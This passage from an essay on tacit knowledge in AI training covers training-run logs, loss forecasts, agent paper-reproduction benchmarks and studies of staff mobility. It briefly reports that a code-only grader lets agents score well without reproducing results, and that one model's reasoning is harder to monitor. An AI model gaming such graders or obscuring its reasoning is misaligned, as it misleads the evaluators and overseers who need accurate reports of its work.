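Deciding what to do about a known fault also takes judgement. Hugging Face restarted its SmolLM3 run, whereas Marin repaired its 32B run partway through. Both teams gave sensible reasons. The bad seeds had affected SmolLM3's weights from the first step, while most of what Marin 32B had learned was still usable. But Marin's engineers did not know this when they added QK-Norm. They thought that at worst the run would diverge and they would discard it.

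In its playbook, Hugging Face calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and argues that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year, citing the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek as examples. This opinion comes from people who have trained models many times, but they offer no comparison to support it, and teams that train often may also have more chips and staff. The history of SmolLM3 supports a weaker version of this claim. Some of the engineers remembered an old bug, which helped them recognize the shuffling problem quickly. They could also compare the new model with an earlier one, whose scores were stored in files that anyone could have used.

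The playbook also estimates that two or three people with enough chips could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. If so, much of what once took a large team is already available in public code and papers.

Experience may count for more in post-training, where a model's faults do not always show up in its scores. Hugging Face's engineers talk to their models as well as testing them. While developing the SmolLM models, they found one that answered "How are you?" with equations because its training examples leaned too heavily towards science. Another conversation led them to a bug that had deleted all system messages (standing instructions that tell an assistant how to behave) from the training data. A recipe can easily tell engineers to talk to the model, but teaching them to notice that something is off is harder. The equations, however, were an obvious fault that took little judgement to spot.

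### A loss predicted in advance

Marin has since predicted the results of several large training runs, which suggests that such runs don't depend mostly on judgement in the moment. It first trained a family of models called Delphi, using the smaller ones to fit a scaling law. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team's published forecast for the largest model, which took 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, came within 0.2% of its final loss. The forecast used 300 times less computation than the run itself.

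The next forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active at a time, and training it also took about 10²³ operations. Before the launch, the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The final loss was lower than predicted, by no more than 1% according to Hall, and the run had no loss spikes.

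A 1% error in the loss can correspond to a large difference in computation. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the loss follows L = 1.7 + kC^(−0.15), where C is the amount of computation and 1.7 is a floor that training cannot get below. At a loss of 2.252, only about 0.55 lies above the floor, so 1% of the loss is about 4% of what can still be improved. Reducing the loss by that much would take about a third more computation. An error of 0.2% corresponds to about 6% more computation.

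Forecasts can expose some hidden faults, but not all. If SmolLM3's engineers had forecast the large run's loss from small models that each fitted on one chip, the bug in the seeds would have pushed the actual loss above the forecast from the start. But if the small models had contained the same bug, the large run would have matched the forecast, which would not have revealed the problem. An accurate forecast also doesn't show whether another recipe would have done better.

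The preregistered run was also smaller than one Marin had already trained. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the earlier Marin 32B took about 1.2×10²⁴ operations, roughly twelve times as many as the preregistered run. The project's latest model is stronger evidence. It has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and training it on 18 trillion tokens took about 2.5×10²⁴ operations by the same rule. About two weeks after the launch, Hall wrote that it was going "almost boringly well". Pretraining finished on 5 November 2026, nearly four weeks before the date that Open Athena had announced. Other teams have had smooth runs at a similar scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of 400 billion parameters that trained on 17 trillion tokens without a single loss spike.

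*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes how Dial spent the month before launch looking for unanticipated problems so that the run would be uneventful. He used the new chips as much as possible and read many plots by eye. In about one run in ten, one fault made the output layer's weights collapse about once every 10,000 steps. A 1,000-step test would have had roughly a 1% chance of showing the fault, but the full run of about 390,000 steps, if affected, would have hit it about 39 times.

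Dial also pushed settings beyond their planned values to see how close they were to failing. In one small model, the gradients for the token embedding table looked fine at the planned learning rate, with the largest spike about 6 times the typical size. At 1.2 times that rate the largest spike was about 60 times the typical size, and at 1.4 times it was about 700 times. The team moved that table to a different optimizer. Such a test replaces some of the judgement that Marin 32B had called for, because engineers can measure how close a setting is to failing instead of deciding whether a curve looks worrying.

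It is hard to attribute all this to better documents, because Marin had also grown from one full-time engineer to ten, and Hall gives Dial much of the credit for the smooth loss curve. But Hall missed the preparations because he was on holiday and then ill, and the project barely slowed down. Another engineer joined only weeks before the launch and still contributed to the data pipeline and the low-level training code. Hall's colleagues had evidently learned whatever he knew that the launch required, though he does not say how much they had read and how much they had heard from him.

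### Larger models and reinforcement learning

All these runs are small by the standards of the leading companies. SmolLM3 took about 2×10²³ operations, and even the 535B model took fewer than Epoch AI estimates were used for DeepSeek's R1, which came out almost two years earlier. The 535B model trained on 768 chips. Frontier developers use many times that number, so a fault too rare to matter in Marin's runs could occur every day in theirs.

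The logs contain even less about large-scale reinforcement learning. Marin first did serious post-training in 2026, on a mixture-of-experts model called Snowball. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) compares pretraining to a marathon and post-training to a hedge maze, full of dead ends and ambiguous signals. The team made more than 100 versions of Snowball, and most got worse on at least some tests. The lineage of the released version includes 14 of them. The team has published a map of all the versions with the data, code and design decisions behind each, whereas a conventional report would probably have described only the 14.

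Feuer also writes that open software for reinforcement learning is immature compared with what frontier laboratories use, and that very little good reinforcement learning data is public. Other young companies have bought private datasets and hired large engineering teams to build their own systems. Marin estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Some of that lag may be due to skill that the other developers have and Marin lacks, but Marin also had less data and was doing this for the first time.

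## Controlled tests of what research papers leave out

The training logs record what went wrong for particular teams, but they cannot show how much one more piece of information would have helped, because nobody trains the same large model twice to find out. Researchers can make that comparison with ordinary machine-learning papers, because AI agents (language models that write code, run it and react to the results) can cheaply try to reproduce dozens of them. The researchers give an agent the paper, add or remove another source of information, and measure how close the agent's program comes to the published result.

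### Four sets of resources

*What Papers Don't Tell You* defines Collins's relational, somatic and collective knowledge as quantities that such an experiment could measure. It starts with the decisions a programmer must make to reproduce a paper's result, then examines which ones an agent can get right with each of four successively larger sets of resources.

| Set | What the agent has | Decisions that first become recoverable |
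|---|---|---|
| R₀ | The paper alone | Explicit |
| R₁ | Also the papers it cites, with their code | Relational |
| R₂ | Also the errors, logs and scores from running the rebuilt program | Somatic |
| R₃ | Also papers, code and test runs from the wider community | Collective |

A decision is tacit if the agent cannot correctly work it out from resources R₀ but can from resources R₃. A tacit decision is relational if the agent first succeeds with R₁, somatic if with R₂, and collective if with R₃.

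Suppose a paper on film recommendations says only that its program "normalizes the inputs". The code of a cited paper shows which formula the authors probably used, so that decision is relational. When the agent runs the program, it crashes on users who have rated nothing, and the agent adds a rule for them, which is somatic. Dozens of other programs in the field drop films with fewer than five ratings, although hardly any paper mentions it, and that convention is collective. (The example is invented.)

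An agent system called PaperRepro applies these ideas. It ranks the cited papers and keeps the few whose code looks most useful. It then sorts the components of that code into those it can reuse, adapt or must write afresh, and assembles a first version. Next it repeatedly runs and repairs the program, using the error messages and the gap between its score and the published one. Finally it consults notes on common practice, which it compiled beforehand by reproducing 191 other papers from the same fields.

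The test set has 40 papers from 2025 or later, covering 10 tasks in recommender systems, time series and graph learning. If the official code scores a and the rebuilt code scores b, the gap is |a − b| / max(a, b). An official score of 0.80 and a rebuilt score of 0.72 give a gap of 10%, and a program that does not run counts as a 100% gap. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%. The best of five other systems averaged 34.7%, and a plain agent that alternated between reasoning and acting averaged almost 80%. All used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the differences came from the information and the procedure.

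### What each part contributes

The ablations removed one part of PaperRepro at a time, in two of the three fields.

| Part removed | Gap in recommendation (%) | Gap in time series (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Analysis of cited papers' code (relational) | 21.8 | 25.4 |
| Notes on community practice (collective) | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Selection of the most useful cited papers | 44.3 | 47.7 |
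| Feedback from running the program (somatic) | 49.6 | 52.3 |

The parts of the system evidently depend on one another. Feedback, for instance, can only repair a first version that someone has assembled, and a poor choice of cited papers spoils everything built on them. These figures therefore can't be read as the share of each kind of knowledge in a typical paper. In recommendation, the four increases total about 109 points. Adding them to the full system's gap of 10.8% would give 120%, but the largest possible gap is 100%.

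The large effect of feedback may also be less interesting than it looks, because it could come largely from fixing programs that crashed. If four programs in ten crashed, each counting as a 100% gap, and the rest had a gap of 10%, the average gap would be 46%, close to what PaperRepro scored without feedback. It is unclear how many actually crashed, but the "somatic" line counts both missing brackets and subtle misunderstandings of the method.

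### Knowledge the definition cannot count

A bigger problem is that the definition counts a decision as tacit only if the agent can recover it from R₃, which consists entirely of documents, code and logs. This excludes any secret the agent failed to guess and anything that could not be written down, so an experiment built on the definition cannot find unwritable knowledge. PaperRepro's remaining 10% gap might come partly from such knowledge, but it might equally come from the agent's mistakes or from chance differences between runs.

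Whether a detail is tacit also depends on the agent reading the paper. A stronger model may infer from the paper alone what a weaker one has to look up, in which case the detail is tacit only for the weaker model. This is consistent with Soler and Zwart's advice to say for whom a piece of knowledge is tacit.

"Somatic" is a poor name for what the second step recovers. Collins meant skills like riding a bicycle, whereas PaperRepro debugs code by reading error messages and making changes. It mostly recovers details that the authors could have stated if they had thought of them.

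PaperRepro also wrote down the "collective" knowledge. Its notes began with rules such as keeping all the data on the same device and progressed to training tricks and advice on simpler designs. When the experimenters gave the notes to four other language models, the models' results improved by 9% to 13% on average. Collins thought people could not make collective knowledge explicit, so conventions that fit in a text file are not collective knowledge in his sense. They may still be most of what an outsider to a research field lacks.

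To test for knowledge that can't be written down, experimenters would need the original authors to hand over every file and answer every question. The experimenters would then check whether a competent outsider still did worse than the authors did when they repeated their own work.

### With and without the authors' code

PaperBench, an earlier benchmark, asked agents to replicate 20 conference papers without the authors' code and graded them against detailed checklists that the authors helped write. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes each checklist as a tree. A language model passes or fails each item at the lowest level, and the weighted scores add up towards the top. A cheaper variant grades only the code, without running it, so an agent can score well without reproducing any result.

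*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter test. Agents had to reproduce one number from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, within a tolerance, by running the experiments themselves. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers released with code, data and weights, and 27% of those missing only the weights. For papers without code, the best agent reproduced 15%.

Missing code probably explains part of that fall, but the authors chose what to release, and those who released no code may have written about harder methods. Even the best agent also failed on most papers whose authors had released everything, so what papers omit cannot be the main reason for those failures. In 63 of 400 attempts, an agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their chip time. Stopping early is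 common enough that the PaperBench set-up in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* includes repeated reminders that the agent has plenty of time left. The agents lacked something like the patience that the Glasgow physicists learned from Checkhov.

The papers also had real omissions. Only 20 of the 100 gave enough detail for Salunkhe and colleagues to take the computing cost straight from the text, and in 7 cases a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper.

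The experiment has no human results for the same papers. The nearest comparison Salunkhe and colleagues offer is Edward Raff's earlier effort, which reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. Raff used different papers and a different standard of success, so the results are not directly comparable, but his success rate does suggest that many papers contain enough information for a skilled person to reproduce them. The four agents were also not the best available, because testing Claude, GPT and Gemini models would have cost too much.

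Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a larger and looser trial. Over 19 days, 1,221 people with coding agents examined 2,226 papers from the ICML 2026 conference. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266, or 12%, as fully reproduced. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Some of those teams surely made mistakes, but conflicts would also arise if a paper's method can be carried out in several ways that give different results.

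Readers' questions are another way to find out what a paper omits. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects the problems that people reported on the public code pages of 1,149 papers. These reports may be the closest thing to a record of mismatched salience, because each one marks a place where the authors had not foreseen what somebody would need.

### Agents against human recipes

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without the documents. The agents had no internet access and started with basic code, a goal and a time limit. The experimenters compared their results with those of published human recipes on the same hardware. In the pretraining task, an agent had 12 hours on four chips to train a language model from scratch, and the recipe for OLMo 2 was the comparison. The other five tasks included midtraining, reinforcement learning for a coding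 agent, and writing software to serve a model with 320 billion parameters. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human recipe on all six tasks. The other ten agents averaged less than half its overall score.

Working without documents is less of a handicap for a language model than for a person, because the model has probably trained on many of the relevant papers and programs. The pretraining comparison also favours the agents, because the OLMo team designed its recipe for a far longer run, while an agent could choose one to suit a 12-hour run. Still, Opus 5.5 got every stage to work with nobody to ask, so for small models, very little of the necessary skill seems to require contact with people who have done the job.

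### Rules that experts follow but do not state

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to recover experts' judgement, which is a different task from recovering a missing setting. The experts were mathematics tutors replying to a primary-school pupil who had just made a mistake. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and produced a three-step guide: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues instead gave 320 conversations to the language model GPT-4o, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. One of the resulting guides has eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort and asking questions that lead her to see the error.

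In the first study, GPT-4o used the guides to respond to 122 new mistakes and then graded the responses from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Responses written with the model's guide scored 0.25 points higher than those written with the experts' guide and 0.72 points higher than those written without a guide. The second study used people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, about 90 for each guide. Without help, they scored 0.84 points below the experts. With the experts' guide, they scored 0.43 points below the experts, and with the model's guide they scored about the same as the experts.

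The improvement was mainly in tone. Novices who had the model's guide wrote more caring replies than those who had the experts' guide, and they opened about 60% of their replies with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either study. When GPT-4o used general tips from two college web pages, its answers were about as good overall as with the model's guide, but less useful.

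The experts could probably have stated these rules. Their own guide already listed encouraging the student, but as one of about ten options under a single step, whereas the model's guide made it an instruction near the top. A fairer test of what experts can articulate would have asked them to write instructions for beginners. GPT-4o's answers outscored the experts' replies, so the model's guide may partly have captured what the grader liked. Eight experienced tutors who rated 40 of the answers agreed fairly well with the model's overall ranking (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54).

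Despite these doubts, the method is promising for knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been. The guides improved when the model was given more than a handful of conversations, which suggests that it was finding real patterns. Newer Claude models gave similar results, though an older and weaker one failed. A laboratory could try the same method on its records of which training runs its engineers stopped, restarted or left alone. Nobody seems to have published such an attempt. Training decisions would be harder than tutoring because it may take weeks to tell whether a decision about a run was good, while a good reply to a pupil is easy to recognize.

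Models can also collect knowledge by asking people for it. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025), an agent questioned employees about a company's data table and recovered the full description in 94.9% of 864 trials. However, the employees were simulated, and they could state every fact in the description.

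### Know-how in transcripts and weights

AI laboratories may soon have much better material for this than tutors do. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their researchers increasingly let agents run experiments but still judge which results to trust. When an agent debugs a program, a transcript records each command, error and abandoned fix, whereas most of an engineer's failed ideas leave no trace when she does the work herself. OpenAI says that long sessions in its coding tool Codex used to lose details such as why a fix had failed, because the model compressed its history into a summary. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model can keep notes and search earlier messages and test results.

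As agents come to write most of a laboratory's code, more of the knowledge that once went unwritten is recorded in its archives and protected only by secrecy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a safety simulation that drew on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, which gives some idea of the size of these archives. An engineer who leaves can remember only some of her team's experiments, but someone who copies the archive gets all of them, including the ones that failed, and can have a model search them. The company's protection then depends more on its computer security than on how hard the knowledge is to explain.

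Transcripts record what an agent did better than why it did it. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, and that its reasoning is harder to monitor. Some know-how may never appear in a transcript because it has become a habit of the model. Suppose a company trains its coding model on thousands of its own engineering tasks, and the model starts to lower the learning rate for one type of layer. The runs go well, so the engineers accept the change, and after a year no employee can say why the company does it.

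Such a habit would be as tacit as anything Polanyi described. People struggle to pass on skills that are hard to put into words, but a model's skills are copied along with its weights, and customers who rent the model get some of them too. In OpenAI's tests, Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. A documents-only builder can now pay for help of that quality without hiring anyone. But somebody had already noticed all of these bugs, so the score is little evidence of how Astra would handle faults like the one in SmolLM3's random seeds, where the hard part was suspecting that anything was wrong.

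### When one attempt costs millions

Trying again is cheap in the experiments on papers. An attempt in Salunkhe and colleagues' benchmark cost $12.21 on average, and with 73 successes in 400 attempts, each success cost about $67. If a frontier run cost, for illustration, $5 million and succeeded at the same rate, each success would cost about $27 million. PaperRepro's performance fell most when it could not run its program and learn from the result. A frontier team can least afford that kind of feedback at full size. Small trial runs catch crashes but may miss faults like those in Marin 32B and SmolLM3, which became clear only after a trillion tokens or more.

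Agents already do worse on papers that need more compute. In the group with the highest compute limit, 96 hours on one advanced chip, they succeeded once in 48 attempts, although they used only 6% of the time available. That group had just 12 papers, and Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that these papers were also more complex. Training SmolLM3, a small model by current standards, took roughly 250,000 chip-hours, over 2,500 times that limit.

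A method that works on small models may also fail to help a large one. gentic.news reports that Claude agents at Anthropic searched for better ways to train a model with a weaker model as its teacher, using models of 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. When Anthropic applied the winning method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, the improvement was not statistically significant. OpenAI similarly warns that its own small training test does not demonstrate the ability to "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs".

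The papers are also easier to rebuild because much of what they depend on is public. In recommendation and time series, more than 70% of the code in PaperRepro's first versions was copied or adapted from cited papers, and anyone could get the test data. Someone imitating a closed model has neither the company's code nor its data. The standard of success also differs. A reproduction with a 10% gap in results is respectable for a paper on film recommendations, but the same gap between two frontier models could be the leader's entire advantage.

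## Studies of what workers carry to a new employer

A company that cannot reconstruct a rival's method from papers can try to hire someone who has used it. An engineer who changes employers brings facts she can state, such as what was in a data mixture or that a promising idea failed. She also brings skills, such as noticing when a training run needs attention. But she leaves behind her old team's routines, including the test scripts a colleague maintained, the habit of checking one another's launches, and a shared sense of whom to ask about a strange plot.

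Facts, skill and routines should have different effects when a worker changes employers. Her new colleagues keep the facts she tells them even if she resigns after a month. They lose her skill when she leaves, unless they have worked beside her long enough to learn it. If her success depended on her old employer's routines, she will do worse in the new job than in the old one. Economists and management researchers have studied these effects in several industries, though usually with data that show one of them well and the others poorly.

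### Chip engineers and patent citations

Some of the best-known evidence that engineers take knowledge with them when they move comes from semiconductors. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999), Almeida and Kogut looked at which later patents cited important chip inventions. Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so citations roughly show who drew on whose work. But chip companies cluster together, so many citing patents would come from nearby even if knowledge did not spread locally. Researchers therefore match each citing patent with a control, a patent from the same period and technology that does not cite the original. If, to use invented figures, 30 of every 100 patents citing a Silicon Valley invention came from the valley, compared with 20 of every 100 controls, the extra 10 would suggest that knowledge spread locally.

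Almeida and Kogut used patent citations to trace the spread of knowledge. They found that it spread locally only in certain regions, especially Silicon Valley, and linked this to engineers moving between local firms. Almeida's thesis, *The localization of technological knowledge in the international semiconductor industry*, found no sign of local spread in Japan or Europe. Anyone can read a patent, so if citations still cluster where engineers change jobs, the engineers are probably passing on something that readers elsewhere do not get from the document.

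The knowledge a recruit brings to a new employer could be quite ordinary. She may tell her new colleagues which patent is worth reading, a fact she can state in one sentence. Patent citations record explicit knowledge, so they trace the movement of tacit knowledge only if workers carry the two together.

One result in the thesis casts doubt on this assumption. Knowledge of chip design spread locally but knowledge of fabrication did not, even though one would expect hands-on experience to matter more in fabrication. Engineers may have been unable to take fabrication knowledge with them because it depended on a particular plant's machines and teams. Or they may have taken plenty of it, but their new employers kept it secret, so no patent cited it. Citations would look the same in both cases. Almeida also interviewed engineers to help interpret the numbers, and other researchers have used job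 performance, employment records or company output instead of citations.

Employment records are especially useful for studying AI researchers, because what they write changes when they change jobs. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publications to US Census records for 42,000 AI researchers, so they could follow people who had stopped publishing. After a permanent move from a university to industry, a researcher published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents, or about six times as many. Counting only papers would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about these researchers' productivity from counting only patents. Much of the change may reflect what their employers want them to write down.

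### Analysts who moved alone or with colleagues

*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) measures more directly how people perform after a move. It followed 1,052 star Wall Street analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stars were analysts whom professional investors had voted among the best in their industry in *Institutional Investor*'s annual ranking. Analysts suit this kind of study because little except the employer changes when they move. Most who moved stayed in New York, covered the same companies and served the same clients.

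Star analysts who switched banks did about 20% worse on average, and had not recovered five years later. The drop was largest for those who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. Those who moved between similar banks fell behind for two years and then caught up with analysts who had stayed put. Those who moved from a smaller bank to one of the six often did about as well as before. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that her old assistant could have found in less than an hour.

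Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) found in *Can They Take It With Them?* that the decline in performance was especially marked among stars who moved alone, while those who brought team members had no significant decline in the short or long term. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that part of what looks like people's individual skill depends on the group they work with.

The result is harder to interpret, though, because investors voted on analysts' service and accessibility as well as their forecasts. A star could lose votes because her new bank had fewer salespeople, even if her judgement was as good as ever. Luck may also explain some of the decline. Banks presumably bid for analysts after their best years, and someone who came first partly by luck will tend to rank lower the next year wherever she works. Luck alone does not explain why analysts who brought colleagues did not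 decline, unless banks chose whole teams more carefully than they chose individuals.

Resentment is another possible cause. Groysberg and colleagues report that established staff often avoided an expensive newcomer and withheld information from her. This would hurt a lone star more than one who arrived with her own team. Her performance would then fall because her new colleagues would not cooperate, rather than because she had lost her old team's routines.

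Some groups that moved together have also failed. When the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 professionals to County NatWest, a British-owned firm that was trying to expand in the United States. Most of the stars left within two years because they could not rebuild their businesses there. Barclays' investment bank hired 40 of Drexel's analysts and salespeople and soon lost money on them. In both cases, a large part of a team moved to a bank that lacked much of what had supported it at Drexel.

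### Inventors in Michigan after 1985

People who change jobs differ from those who stay, which complicates all this research, but a change in Michigan's law gave researchers a way around the problem. Since 1905, Michigan had refused to enforce non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for a time after leaving, typically a year or two. In 1985 its legislature repealed the ban as part of a wider reform of competition law, apparently without realising it. Lawyers who practised there at the time remembered no debate about the repeal.

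Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had worked in Michigan or in one of ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. An inventor whose next patent belonged to a different company had changed employers. They then compared the change in Michigan with the change elsewhere:

effect = (Michigan after − Michigan before) − (other states after − other states before).

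The subtraction matters because inventors everywhere were moving more often over these years. Mobility in Michigan did not clearly fall, but it declined relative to mobility in the other states.

Marx and Fleming's later review, *Non-compete Agreements*, puts the relative drop in job changes at 8.1%, so about 92 inventors changed employers for every 100 who otherwise would have. The 2008 draft gives 19.8%, but only for inventors outside the car industry. The effect was stronger for inventors who specialized in a narrow field and for those who mostly built on their own company's patents. Patents are a crude way to track moves because they miss any job in which an inventor patented nothing, and they don't show who had signed a non-compete.

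The study measures whether people moved, not what they took with them. It still bears on skill, because a non-disclosure agreement covers facts an employee learned on the job, while a non-compete also stops her from using abilities she had before she arrived. Marx interviewed a speech-recognition specialist with a doctorate and 20 years in the field, who estimated that her last employer had added perhaps 2% to what she knew. Because of the non-compete she had signed there, she ended up doing data entry.

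Employers use both kinds of contract because a company can easily find out where a former engineer works, but not what she tells her colleagues. Non-competes also work without lawsuits. In Marx's 52 interviews, a quarter of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs left their industry, and none of those who left had been sued. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical workers in Michigan switched industries more often after 1985, and that those who switched earned less. Their skills were apparently worth less in the new field, although having fewer employers to choose from may also have lowered their pay.

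Marx and Fleming also report a study by Singh and Marx, which found that knowledge spread less where courts could enforce non-competes. This fits the view that people carry knowledge between firms but does not show whether they carry it as facts or as skill. California has long refused to enforce non-competes, so AI companies there must rely mainly on secrecy, pay and loyalty.

### AI workers and their new employers' output

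Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, avoided citations by measuring what hiring did for a company's output. They used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers' moves among more than 16,000 US companies. They then estimated a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in which output depends on powers of its inputs. In outline,

log Y = a + b log K + c log L + d log A + s log S,

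where Y is the company's output, K its capital, L its labour, A its own investment in AI, and S the AI investment of the companies it hires AI workers from. If s is 0.02, for instance, a 1% increase in S goes with a 0.02% increase in output.

The benefit from other companies' AI investment was two to three times as large as the benefit from their investment in ordinary information technology, after allowing for the number of workers. Companies gained little from others' AI investment unless they hired from firms that had few layers of management and routinely ran rapid experiments.

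This suggests that the recruits brought skill as well as facts. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary IT knowledge has tended to spread from large firms with standardized, written procedures. If AI workers mainly carried such procedures, those firms should have been the best to hire from. Wang and colleagues argue instead that flat, experimental firms produce generalists who have seen what fails in practice. But such firms may also attract more capable people, who would have been just as useful wherever they had worked before.

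Companies that recruit from good sources may be better run in other ways too. Wang and colleagues tried to address this by using sources of variation in hiring that individual companies did not choose, such as differences in non-compete enforcement between states. Their sample also covers the whole economy, so a typical recruit probably adapted a pricing or recommendation system and had never trained a frontier model.

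| Study | What it measured | Facts | Skill | Team routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almeida and Kogut | Patent citations | Directly | Only if it travels with facts | No |
| Groysberg and colleagues | Investors' votes | Hardly | Mixed with the bank's support | Fairly directly |
| Marx and colleagues | Job changes | No | Indirectly, through specialists | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Company output | Mixed with skill | Mixed with facts | Only at the source firm |

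### Why the same recruit is worth more to some teams

What a company gets from a recruit also depends on what it already knows. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, gave that name to a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. This ability comes largely from related knowledge the firm already has. In one of their examples, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than those who didn't, partly because they understood what the various programming concepts were for.

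The same applies to a recruit who tells two AI teams to put QK-Norm in their next model. A team with a working training system can add it in an afternoon and test it on small models, but one that has never trained a model has nothing to add it to and can't tell whether this advice matters more than the other fifty things she has said. Documents work the same way. The five features that DeepMind named in its AlphaFold 2 talk were very useful to a university team that already ran a leading prediction system.

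A simplified version of the idea is

Z = R + g(R) × E,

where Z is the useful knowledge a firm gains, R is what it gains from its own research, E is the outside knowledge it meets, and g is the fraction of E that it can use. The important feature is that g rises with R. Suppose E is 100 for both of two firms. One has done 10 units of research and can use 10% of what it meets, so it ends up with 20. The other has done 40 units and can use 60%, so it ends up with 100. The second firm did four times as much research and has five times as much knowledge. (These numbers are invented too.) Cohen and Levinthal expected a firm's own research to matter most in fields where outside knowledge is hard to learn. If anybody could use it without special expertise, g would be the same for everyone.

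Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could buy this capacity by hiring. New technical staff take a long time to become useful because they must learn the firm's particular needs and routines, many of them tacit. A single expert who follows outside developments is not enough either, since her colleagues need some background to understand what she tells them. In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing may become unable to judge what it is missing, and catching up later costs more. They call this "lockout."

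Their evidence for this was indirect. They drew on psychology for how individuals learn, and tested the theory on companies by checking whether research spending responded to the incentive to learn. They did not compare the results when two companies received the same recruit.

### Predictions for hiring

If routines matter, a lone recruit should help a new employer less than each member of a group that has worked together. Companies that hire whole groups probably also buy more chips, so a fair test would compare gains at the same level of computing power. If lone recruits help just as much per person, the knowledge workers bring is probably facts or individual skill.

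If absorptive capacity matters, experienced teams should gain most from the same recruit. Research on star employees partly supports this. According to HEC Paris' *Research*, John Mawdsley and his co-authors found that hiring a superstar often hurts performance, but works out better when the star joins a group that is already doing well. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What It Takes to Make ‘Star’ Hires Pay Off* reports that analysts did better the more high-quality colleagues they had. In both cases, strong groups may also choose recruits better.

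The prediction that experienced teams learn more from a recruit should fail when the team already knows most of what she knows. Suppose an experienced team has 60% of her knowledge and can use 90% of the rest, while a team of beginners has 10% and can use 20% of the rest. The experienced team gains 0.4 × 0.9, or 36% of what she knows, and the beginners gain 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. But if the experienced team already has 85%, it gains only 13.5%, less than the beginners. Skilled teams that are some way behind the recruit's old employer should therefore gain the most. Cohen and Levinthal make the related point that people inside a firm need enough knowledge in common to communicate and enough differences to learn from one another.

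Where recruits come from should matter as well as how many a company hires. To test this, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) examines whether a company's position in the network of AI job moves helps predict its later performance, after accounting for the size of its AI workforce. Online professional profiles show who moved where, but not what a recruit told her colleagues or did for them.

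Researchers could learn more about whether a recruit brought facts or skill by studying what happens after she leaves. If the team keeps its gains in the following month, she had probably given it facts or stayed long enough to teach her skill. If its results slip back, the team had been relying on skill that it never learned. Few companies would let outsiders see the records this requires, but an AI laboratory could make the comparison with its own logs of who launched, repaired and stopped each run.

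## Staff moves between AI laboratories and the trade-secret cases

AI companies keep such logs private, so outsiders have to judge from who moved where and what the new employer released afterwards. Researchers can take know-how to a rival by changing jobs, founding a company, leaving in a group, or talking to friends elsewhere. Job profiles and press reports cover the first three fairly well. Nobody seems to have measured these conversations, but they clearly happen. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, draws partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders of frontier laboratories.

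### Who leaves and where they go

The fullest recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that in the second quarter of 2023 Google DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about 2. In 2025, Meta hired 3 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

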